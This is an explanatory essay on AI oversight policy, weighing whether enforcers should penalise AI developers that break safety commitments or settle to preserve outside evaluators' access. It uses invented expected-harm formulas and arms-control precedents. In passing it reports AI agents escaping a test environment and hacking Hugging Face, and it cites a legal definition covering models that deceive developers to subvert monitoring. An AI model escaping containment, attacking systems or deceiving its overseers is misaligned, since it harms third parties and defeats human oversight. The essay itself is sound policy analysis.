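# Punishing AI safety violators or keeping them under inspection

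## What AI oversight depends on, and what a penalty can cost

AI oversight means checking whether the companies that train the most capable AI models keep their promises and obey the law. Regulators and government testing institutes do some of this work, and independent evaluators do a good deal of it. States may need similar checks on each other if they sign an agreement limiting AI. Most of what inspectors need to see belongs to the party they are inspecting, which can often refuse them access. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have faced this difficulty for decades.

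Suppose a company promises in its published safety policy to monitor every AI agent it runs internally, meaning any model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. An outside evaluator invited by the company reads the logs and finds a group of agents that nobody monitored for three months. The state's attorney general could sue for a fine, but the company could respond by legally ending the evaluator's visit. The attorney general might then win a judgment over this lapse while nobody outside the company is in a position to find the next one. If the attorney general does nothing, the evaluator keeps reading the logs, but the company learns that it can break its promise without being punished.

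The policy, the evaluator and the logs together form a verification regime, meaning the rules, inspectors and data that outsiders use to check whether a party keeps its obligations. Access is what the inspectors can see: sites, models, records, logs and staff. The company's statement that it monitors every agent is a declaration, which is a party's own account of what it holds or did. A declaration is of little use until somebody can check it. Accountability means a public finding of responsibility with consequences, such as a fine, court order, sanction or prosecution.

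The attorney general and the company might also settle. In a settlement, the enforcer limits or postpones penalties in return for stated conduct, here perhaps restoring monitoring and letting the evaluator read logs for two more years. Whether the company still honours the deal in its second year depends a good deal on leverage, which is whatever the enforcer can still give or withhold after signing. Suspending the fine preserves leverage because the attorney general can still collect it, whereas cancelling it at signing leaves nothing to withhold, and the evaluator again relies on the company's goodwill.

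The body that punishes violators is often not the one that inspects them. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites but cannot discipline a state it catches. It reports to the UN Security Council and to member states, and they decide what to do. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons relies on them in much the same way. AI oversight is similarly split. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and investigates their developers, can publish its findings but cannot fine anyone. An attorney general can sue a company but has no part in its arrangements with METR, and may not know what a lawsuit would interrupt.

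### Taking stock of access

For that reason, an enforcer's first task is to list every source of information about the party in question before deciding on any penalty. For each source, the enforcer notes who can cut it off, how fast, and what would replace it.

Sources of information for oversight differ in what happens when the inspected party refuses to cooperate. If a law compels access, refusal is an offence, but if access rests on consent, the party can withdraw it without breaking a law. Some information doesn't require the party's cooperation because it comes from satellite images, power use, chip sales, the victims of an incident, or employees who decide to talk. Overseers can learn the same fact from more than one source, and each is worth recording because a penalty may cut off one and leave another available.

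### What the law compels

Three American states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that the law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps. Stricter duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

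A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk, works with third parties and protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation if the company breaks its published commitments or fails to file a required incident report. For a company just over the revenue threshold, each penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

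SB 53 also requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must send the same office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models.

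New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has a shorter reporting window than California's law, at 72 hours, and requires more detailed frameworks, but Kodama and Chen consider the two laws otherwise quite similar. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date. In "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

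Until those audits begin, the three laws mostly require declarations. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI reviewed the reporting rules in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). They note that all three states define a critical safety incident in identical words. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the laws arguably do not cover even the break-in of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

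Even a report that the law requires may contain little more than a date and a brief summary. Arnold and Llerena want legislators to give the agencies that receive these reports powers to investigate, because officials often cannot know which details they need until after a serious event. Litigation can also provide details missing from a report, since a court can order a defendant to produce documents. A lawsuit can therefore increase access to information as well as reduce it, though slowly and mainly for the events in dispute. Arnold and Llerena add that some of the state laws restrict what an agency may pass on from companies' assessments of their internal use. An inventory should therefore record which office holds each document, because a federal official planning a penalty may have no right to read a summary held by a state agency.

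The European Commission has more means of oversight. The EU's AI Act places safety duties on any company that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, a tenth of California's threshold, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, and must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. The Commission warns in its guidelines that companies in Meta's position should expect more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models, because the AI Office will understand less of what they do. Signing the code is voluntary, but a signatory that withdrew would still have the same duties under the Act and would probably face more questions.

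Under the code, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of model weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send further reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report analyzing the root causes within 60 days after that. These reports give officials far more to test against later evidence than the American laws do. Signatories must also bring in qualified external evaluators for new frontier models and give them adequate access, with exceptions for models similar to ones already judged safe. The code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days before release. Where security permits, they may receive a version of the model with minimal guardrails.

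Kodama and Chen wrote in January that enforcement would start in August 2026, so the Commission has had these powers for four months at most, and there is little practice to judge them by. The powers are strong on paper. Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also fine a developer for refusing to supply information or model access. A developer can lawfully avoid inspection only by keeping its model off the European market, which is expensive.

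Compelled access has its own weakness, because legislators can repeal or override it. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor, including one that would place transparency, incident-reporting and outside-audit duties on developers of advanced AI. Congress is slow to pass such laws, and a federal law might replace the state duties with better ones. But an enforcer who gives up an evaluator's access in 2026 because Illinois audits will arrive in 2028 is relying on the Illinois law surviving until then.

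A developer cannot end its legal duty to report, but it can disclose less in its filings. It can describe an incident in two sentences, or decide that an ambiguous event meets none of the statutory conditions for reporting. It can start doing this the day after a penalty, and an agency that sees only the filings will have trouble noticing.

### What developers allow

Much of what outsiders know in detail about frontier models comes from access that developers chose to give. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models by arrangement with the companies. In a written answer for the Foreign Office on 3 December, the UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), Chris Elmore described "strong relationships" with developers, including Anthropic, and confirmed that the institute still tests the most capable models before release. The testing depends on those relationships. In a letter of 4 September, the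 House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had already asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what incident-reporting requirements applied.

METR is in a similar position. It says on its home page that it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and that the companies have also given it access and tokens, the units in which they measure use of their models. METR is also a partner of the British institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. A company that stopped cooperating with METR could therefore weaken the expertise that public bodies rely on, even if it kept answering every official letter.

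METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the fullest example of consent-based access so far. METR assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This matters because a company whose models help build their successors could move too fast for the people checking it. METR kept the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

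METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times that rate, and different ways of analysing the benchmark data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Outsiders could not have reached that estimate from public material, partly because a model can be in use inside a company before the public sees it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) highlights that METR could see the date on which a model became available to most Anthropic employees. Some of those models never went on sale, so a count of public launches would miss them and whatever they contributed to the next model.

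The access also let METR compare what Anthropic published with what it wrote for internal use. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but said it was less than twofold. In the private version, as Brinsa recounts, the company put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 on one leading indicator from the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

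Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator treated the public wording as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids. The best evidence would be the private version that Anthropic chose to show METR. Anthropic would face a fine of up to $1 million because it had opened its files, and it and every other developer watching would know that a firm with closed files ran no such risk. Arnold and Llerena see the same problem in voluntary incident disclosure, where companies that offer information will attract more scrutiny than companies that do not. One response is safe-harbour rules, which protect those who report their own violations from some penalties.

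What METR could pass on also depended on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, although Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, and it could redact any non-public information from the published assessment. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the material was confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. It could also disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

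Members of Parliament also failed to get the unredacted report. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for it. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in a letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne replied the same day in a letter with the same heading (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason not to publish material doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that scrutinises the industry. That is a fair reply to the reason Anthropic gave, since rival laboratories would learn nothing from a copy the committee kept confidential, and the company's remaining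 worry would have to be leaks.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) objects more broadly to this kind of arrangement in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. The science of loss-of-control risk is young, companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. If she is right, an enforcer should give an evaluator's private access less weight than it seems to deserve, because a verdict that other experts cannot examine does little to settle what the rules should be. Private access still has some value, since without METR's access the public would have had only the company's wording.

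The terms on which companies grant access also change. Between February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluators could state that the companies had made no redactions important to the conclusions beyond those the report noted. In a study eight months later, the most informative evidence at Anthropic was mostly off limits. This contrast does not show that Anthropic became more secretive, because the two studies asked different questions, and facts about how to speed up research are worth more to a competitor than facts about how a company supervises its agents. But it does suggest that an evaluator with the right to disclose redactions can warn an enforcer that access is narrowing well before it ends.

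One case suggests that harsh criticism need not end an evaluator's access. In May, METR (2026) published a review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It faulted the company's staff survey for its sample size and framing. Three months later METR had deeper access than before, and in October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic had its own reasons for granting access. It wrote that it wanted to be publicly accountable for decisions whose evidence it could not publish, and it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A critical review is also much milder than a fine, and a single company that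 had called for more scrutiny of its industry is weak evidence about the others.

The speed of a withdrawal is easier to judge. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company-supplied equipment. Unless a contract provides for notice, the company could collect the equipment in an afternoon. It would more likely do something less visible, such as declining more requests or redacting more material. It could also change evaluators, since it already works with SecureBio and Accenture, and the pledge, as the company describes it, names no particular evaluator. Even a competent replacement would need months to learn what METR's staff already know about where to look.

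### What outsiders can learn without the developer

Some information about AI development does not come through the developer. Commercial satellite images show data centres being built, with their cooling equipment and substations. Utilities and grid planners know how much electricity a large site draws, and manufacturers, distributors and export-licensing offices have records of chip sales. A developer cannot order any of them to stop collecting this information, though it can make their job harder by generating its own power or renting computing capacity through another firm. Access can also end if an imaging company stops selling pictures of a region or a government classifies its licensing data. These sources cannot replace logs or interviews, because they show capacity, such as how many chips a company could be running, but give little information about what it runs on them. They suit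 a rule that limits the scale of computing much better than a rule about monitoring agents or telling the truth in a risk report, and they will matter more for states than for companies.

Anyone with an account can use a released model, and outside researchers test these models constantly. The developer could stop this only by giving up its customers. But this testing is limited, as Brinsa pointed out, because the company may use the models that matter most internally long before it releases them, if it releases them at all.

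Victims are another source of information, and a punished company does not control what they disclose. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in five days before OpenAI revealed that its own agents had caused it. But this kind of detection always comes late, because the harm must first reach someone able to notice it.

Whistleblowers can describe conduct that satellite images and chip records cannot show. California protects employees who work on risk assessment or management when they tell the attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues responsible for the matter about a specific and substantial danger. It also protects any California-based employee who reports a breach of SB 53, which would include a company's violation of its own published safety policy. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In Europe,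 employees whose contracts fall under EU law gained enforceable protection in August 2026, and the AI Office runs an online tool for reports. No one can cut off this source entirely, but a company can shrink it by telling fewer employees what is happening, and an enforcer can shrink it by ignoring reports. An engineer who has watched a colleague's report lead to nothing has less reason to risk a career by making another. Leniency can therefore reduce access too, which an enforcer will miss by considering only the access a penalty would close off.

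A whistleblower's report usually needs somebody to confirm it. Wasil gives the example of Iran's secret nuclear programme, which Iranian whistleblowers revealed. IAEA inspectors, who could visit the sites, then found the country in violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI regulator that received a good tip but had no way to see the logs could not confirm it as the IAEA did.

So a regulator considering a fine against Anthropic in December 2026 could expect to keep the Californian filings, the Commission's powers, the public models and whatever employees chose to report. The fine would put at risk METR's access inside the company, which is how anyone outside has compared the company's declarations with its records. European evaluation requests might replace part of that access, and the Illinois audits might replace another part from 2028. The table shows who could end each source.

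| Source of information | Legal basis | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, 15-day incident reports and internal-use summaries (California) | SB 53, in force | State legislature or Congress; the developer can only file less detail |
| 72-hour incident reports and safety frameworks (New York) | RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | State legislature or Congress |
| Annual independent audits (Illinois) | SB 315, from 2028 | State legislature or Congress |
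| Information requests and model evaluations (European Commission) | EU AI Act | EU legislators; the developer only by leaving the EU market |
| Pre-release tests by the UK AI Security Institute | None; developers agree to them | The developer, at once |
| METR's work inside Anthropic | Agreement with the company, plus a public pledge to use outside evaluators | Anthropic, at once or by degrees |
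| Satellite images, power use, chip sales | None needed from the developer | Imaging firms, utilities, chip sellers, governments |
| Tests of released models | None needed beyond an account | The developer, by withdrawing the model |
| Victims' disclosures | None needed from the developer | The victim, by keeping silent |
| Whistleblowers | SB 53 and California labour law; EU Whistleblowing Directive | Nobody outright; secrecy, fear or official neglect can shrink it |

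## Weighing a penalty against lost access

A fine can make a company less likely to break its promises again, but it can also cause inspectors to lose the access they need to notice new violations. An enforcer can compare these effects by estimating how much harm later violations would do before anyone caught them under each possible response.

The attorney general in the earlier example must either sue over the unmonitored AI agents or settle. A settlement may also persuade the company's rivals that such lapses have minor consequences. The values in this table are invented and only illustrate the calculation.

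| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| H | Harm from a violation that nobody catches in time | 100 |
| dA | Chance of catching a violation in time with access | 0.8 |
| d0 | Chance of catching a violation in time without access | 0.2 |
| vP | Chance that the party violates again after punishment | 0.2 |
| vS | Chance that the party violates again after a settlement | 0.3 |
| x | Chance that punishing ends access | 0.5 |
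| n | Number of onlookers, meaning other parties that see how the enforcer responds | 0 or 4 |
| Δ | Rise in each onlooker's chance of violating once it sees a settlement | 0.05 |

Expected harm after punishing = vP·H·[1 − (x·d0 + (1 − x)·dA)]

Expected harm after settling = vS·H·(1 − dA) + n·Δ·H·(1 − dA)

The expression in square brackets is the chance that inspectors miss a new violation, allowing for the possibility that they have lost access. The last term in the formula for settling adds the onlookers' violations.

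The first case has no onlookers. If the attorney general sues, inspectors keep their access half the time, so the chance of catching a new violation falls to 0.5, halfway between 0.8 with access and 0.2 without it. The company violates again with probability 0.2, and half of those violations do their full harm, so the expected harm is 10. If the attorney general settles, the company is more likely to violate again, but inspectors miss only one violation in five, and the expected harm is 6. Settling is better here, even though it leads to more violations.

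If four rival developers each become 5 percentage points more likely to violate after seeing a settlement, they add 4 × 0.05 × 100 × 0.2 = 4 to the harm from settling. That raises it to 10, the same as the harm from punishing. So a settlement that makes sense for one company alone may not make sense when its rivals are watching. Even this tie depends on the generous assumption that inspectors see as much inside the rivals as inside the company that settled. If the rivals admit no evaluator, inspectors catch only a fifth of their violations, and the four add 16 instead of 4. The harm from settling is then 22, compared with 10 for punishing.

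Suppose instead that there are no onlookers but the company has given the evaluator an incomplete list of its agents, much as Syria declared only part of its chemical weapons in 2013. If inspectors with access now catch only half of violations, dA is 0.5, and the loss is 13 from punishing and 15 from settling. Losing access matters less when inspectors were seeing only part of what they needed to see. But an enforcer that doesn't know the list is incomplete may still believe that dA is 0.8. It will then calculate a loss of 6 from settling and 10 from punishing, and will settle, although the true figures are 15 and 13. Once one statement in a declaration is proven false, the enforcer should therefore lower its estimate of how much inspectors are catching everywhere else.

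### Which quantities an enforcer can estimate

H, the harm from a serious AI failure, multiplies every term, so its size doesn't affect which response is better. This helps because nobody can reliably estimate H. Its size matters only when the enforcer also counts costs that don't grow with it, such as the expense of a trial.

The enforcer can then avoid guessing x exactly by finding the value at which the two responses do equal harm:

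x = (vS + n·Δ − vP)·(1 − dA) / [vP·(dA − d0)]

Settling is better if the real chance of losing access is higher than this threshold. With the invented numbers, the threshold is one in six with no onlookers, one in two with four onlookers, and five in six after the false declaration. An enforcer who thinks the company would probably, but not certainly, end the evaluator's visit can decide the first and last cases and needs better evidence only for the middle one. The denominator contains dA − d0, the amount access adds to detection. When access adds very little, the threshold rises above one, and punishing is better however likely the company is to retaliate.

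The enforcer can estimate dA and d0 from past violations by asking who found each one and whether they found it in time. For example, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, the July attack on Hugging Face lasted roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. This incident counts as a failure of detection in the formula. A record of known violations will make both chances look too high, since it leaves out violations that nobody found.

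The value of dA also depends on the kind of access. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and has an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to work as an evaluator inside AI companies, but the order of events supports it. Pre-release testing is worth almost nothing for a violation during training, and an enforcer gives up little by putting it at risk. An evaluator who can read internal records is worth much more. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment, and an outsider whose job was to look for such signs might have acted on them. Even then, dA would be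 well below 1. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

Estimating x starts with the legal basis of each source. It is near zero for reports that a law compels, and may be high for an evaluator who is there by invitation. Past cases also help, but they are easy to misread. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Russia left the inspection system of New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States. Russia halted on-site inspections in August 2022, the United States formally accused it of non-compliance in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation a month later. The accusation may not be what ended access, since inspections had already stopped and President Vladimir Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason for the suspension. The estimate of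 x should include only the risk that punishing adds, because a settlement does not preserve access that is likely to end anyway.

After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018 and brought back its sanctions, Iran at first kept to its commitments, then complied less as the sanctions intensified, while inspections continued. Parties can cut back access gradually, so x is better understood as the share of useful access that the enforcer expects to lose.

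Recent evidence from AI companies is thin. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that nobody was forcing it to, though the terms fell short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. California sued OpenAI on the day the agreements were signed, according to the Los Angeles Times ("California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards", November 2026). So a company can give evaluators access while a regulator is preparing to sue it, but OpenAI had presumably negotiated the agreements before the complaint arrived, and they don't show how it would behave after losing in court.

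The chances of a repeat violation, vP and vS, are harder to estimate because few AI companies have yet paid a penalty or signed a settlement. The best available guide is the reason for the first violation. The onlookers are easy to count, but nobody can observe Δ directly. With four onlookers, the choice depends on whether leniency would make each rival at least 5 percentage points more likely to commit the same violation, so the enforcer can ask whether an increase that large is plausible.

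### Why forgiving looks best afterwards

All of these calculations start after a violation, when no penalty can prevent it, so the enforcer weighs only future harm and forgiveness often looks best. But the company can do the same calculations beforehand. If it can see that the enforcer will prefer 6 to 10, it can expect a settlement, which makes the first violation more attractive. This is the commitment problem, in which an enforcer benefits from promising to punish but, once a violation has happened, benefits from breaking that promise.

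*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle 1960) argues that the risk of detection may not deter a government from violating an arms-control treaty unless it also fears that the consequences will outweigh what it gains by cheating. Ikle's examples of consequences include the reaction of world opinion, the political response of the injured country, and military measures, some of which would only restore the balance while others would go further. Inspectors can detect violations, but if the enforcer always forgives them to keep its inspectors in place, a violator has little to fear from being caught.

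Extending the invented example shows how much deterrence can matter. Suppose the company has a 10 percent chance of committing a first violation if it expects punishment and a 30 percent chance if it expects a settlement. Inspectors miss a fifth of first violations, for an expected harm of 20. They catch the rest, and the further harm is then the figure calculated earlier, 10 if the enforcer punishes or 6 if it settles.

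Always punishing gives an expected loss of 0.1 × (20 + 0.8 × 10) = 2.8. Always settling gives an expected loss of 0.3 × (20 + 0.8 × 6), or about 7.4. Settling would lose its advantage if it raised the chance of a first violation from 10 percent to just over 11 percent.

Cold War history offers a possible example. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, required each country to place its early-warning radars along its borders. The Soviet Union later built some radars of the Pechora type up to 400 kilometres inside its territory, and the United States did not react. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) reports that some observers thought this contributed to the decision to build another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Nobody has proved the connection. But the Pechora sites were arguably legal, while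 the Krasnoyarsk radar was widely regarded as a deliberate breach. That progression is what one would expect if the Soviet Union was testing how much it could do without a response.

An enforcer can solve part of the problem by giving up the power to forgive. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), any party to a dispute, including the accused, could block a ruling and any retaliation, and members authorised sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, which replaced GATT in the 1990s, approves retaliation automatically unless its members unanimously reject it. Snapback, under which suspended penalties return after a new breach, works on the same principle. Some treaties have no similar mechanism. *WMD Compliance and Enforcement in a Changing Global Context* (Wunderlich, Müller and Jakob, 2021) describes enforcement as a weak spot of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty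 because divisions in the IAEA's board and the UN Security Council can prevent a determined response.

A firm promise to punish can discourage a company from letting evaluators in when access depends on its consent. Suppose that a company certain of punishment never lets them in. Inspectors then catch only a fifth of first violations, and the expected harm from always punishing rises to 0.1 × (80 + 0.2 × 16), or about 8.3, which is worse than the 7.4 from always settling. (The 16 is the harm after punishing a company that has no access left to withdraw.) For this reason, models of self-reporting usually recommend a lighter penalty for violations that a party discloses itself. An enforcer could similarly promise in advance to treat violations that evaluators find more leniently than those a company hid from them.

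### The threat to withdraw access

A company that knows how much the enforcer values its access can use that to bargain. With no onlookers and the original invented numbers, the attorney general should sue if the chance of losing access is below one in six. Suppose an accurate estimate is one in ten, so the expected loss is 5.2 from suing and 6 from settling. If the company's lawyers remark that a lawsuit would make it "difficult to continue the evaluation programme", and the attorney general raises the estimate to one in two, the expected loss from suing appears to be 10 and the company gets its settlement. The company gives up nothing by making the remark and never has to carry out the threat.

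The threat of losing access can also influence the evaluator, even if nobody states it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes how developers take part in evaluations voluntarily and assessors need good relations with them to see the next model, so assessors may avoid findings or disclosures that could put that access at risk. In the formula, dA then falls although nobody has withdrawn access, and the enforcer has no obvious way to notice. This does not always happen. METR sharply criticized Anthropic in May and still received deeper access later in the year. Anthropic also says that its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but an evaluator with no financial stake still needs the company's permission to do its work.

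Companies are in a good position to make such threats. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a 2026 paper by Kalkar, Chowdhury and two other AI evaluation researchers, states that frontier companies largely control what outsiders assess, who does the tests, who pays and what becomes public. It concludes that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies. A company can therefore increase its bargaining power by granting more access. The more an evaluator learns that officials could not learn otherwise, the larger the gap between dA and d0, and the more the enforcer stands to lose. Companies may not offer access for that reason, and enforcers should welcome it. But a company that opens its files to invited evaluators while opposing laws that would compel the same access is keeping the power to withdraw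 it.

How far an enforcer should believe a company's threat to expel its evaluator depends on how much the company would lose by carrying it out. Once the company has paid a fine, expelling the evaluator doesn't recover the money. It may raise questions from customers and investors, and in Europe it would probably bring more questions from the AI Office. The company thus has a commitment problem of its own, since it wants the enforcer to expect retaliation but may have little reason to retaliate once it has been fined. But a company that expects many more disputes may retaliate once to be taken seriously later. A company that lost a case on evidence its evaluator found also has an ordinary reason to stop supplying such evidence, whether or not it ever made a threat.

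The enforcer can weaken a company's threat to withdraw access before any dispute begins. The most direct way is to make access compulsory, though legislators have only started to do so. Kalkar and colleagues note that California's SB 813, passed in September, lets evaluators earn an official designation from the state but doesn't oblige any developer to use a designated evaluator. The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act would require large developers to undergo an assessment by a licensed body every six months. Private contracts can also help secure access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling the terms of access, security, independence and legal protection in advance. These terms would shield evaluators who keep to agreed methods from legal action and explicitly preserve their right to blow the whistle. A contract could also require the company to give notice before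 ending an evaluation, so that the enforcer has time to respond, and make ending one during an investigation a breach in itself.

Similarly, the interim agreement on strategic weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 banned each side from deliberate concealment that impeded the other's monitoring, chiefly by satellite. Such concealment was a violation whatever it hid. The rule left room for argument. Chayes and Chayes recount that the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while modifying them, despite the ban, and the next treaty had to ban such shelters expressly.

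### Two views of why parties break agreements

Whether a party will violate again depends largely on why it did so the first time, and scholars have argued for decades about why states violate treaties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes hold that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. They give three reasons. Officials have limited time, so they follow an existing rule rather than reassess every day whether following it is worthwhile. States negotiate treaties over years and sign only what suits them reasonably well. And most officials feel obliged to keep a treaty once it is in force. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that nobody can prove a general tendency to comply, but they defend it as the more useful starting assumption for anyone trying to improve compliance.

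On their account, most apparent breaches occur because treaty language is often ambiguous, because some states lack the money or expertise to do what they promised, or because large social or economic changes take time. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is an example of states lacking the means to comply. Four years after it was signed, only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report their yearly consumption of these chemicals. A group of experts found that most of those that had not reported were developing countries that could not do so without technical help.

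Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, much as American police tolerate drivers who go about ten miles an hour over the limit. They therefore favor better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. They think retaliation costs too much and may damage future cooperation, a concern close to an enforcer's worry about losing access.

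Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is generally high but dispute what this proves. They give the example of a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes, because it has switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states may comply with most treaties because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They call a treaty deeper the more it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating while others comply.

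They illustrate this with a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement. As the promised cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. The threat of two periods of punishment, in which the injured country puts its tariffs back up, is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. No punishment, even a permanent one, can sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. In the model, a penalty works if the violator loses at least as much from it as it gained from the violation, regardless of whether the penalty is proportionate to the harm.

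From 1954 to 1978, oil tankers discharged far more oil at sea than the rules allowed. Compliance became almost perfect after the rules changed to require separate ballast tanks. Scholars who favour the approach of Chayes and Chayes credit better design and openness, since an inspector can see a tank far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both explanations are probably right. The case is also relevant to AI oversight because a tanker could not refuse inspection without giving up access to the port, so the authorities could punish it without losing the ability to inspect it.

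The Krasnoyarsk radar case also gives some support to each side. The United States did not withdraw from the ABM Treaty, which Chayes and Chayes take as evidence that even security agreements can survive a serious breach. But it did put pressure on the Soviet Union by linking the radar to progress on future arms agreements, though no one described this as a penalty. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and agreed to eliminate the installation.

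Downs and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement matters much less than they suppose if few important agreements tempt states to cheat, and that this temptation is hard to measure. They also grant that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement or dispute resolution. The temptation is easier to see in AI, where a developer that skips a slow safety step can release its model sooner than rivals that don't. By contrast, SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework requires little change from companies that already published one, so near-perfect compliance with it would be weak evidence of how they would treat a rule that slowed their training.

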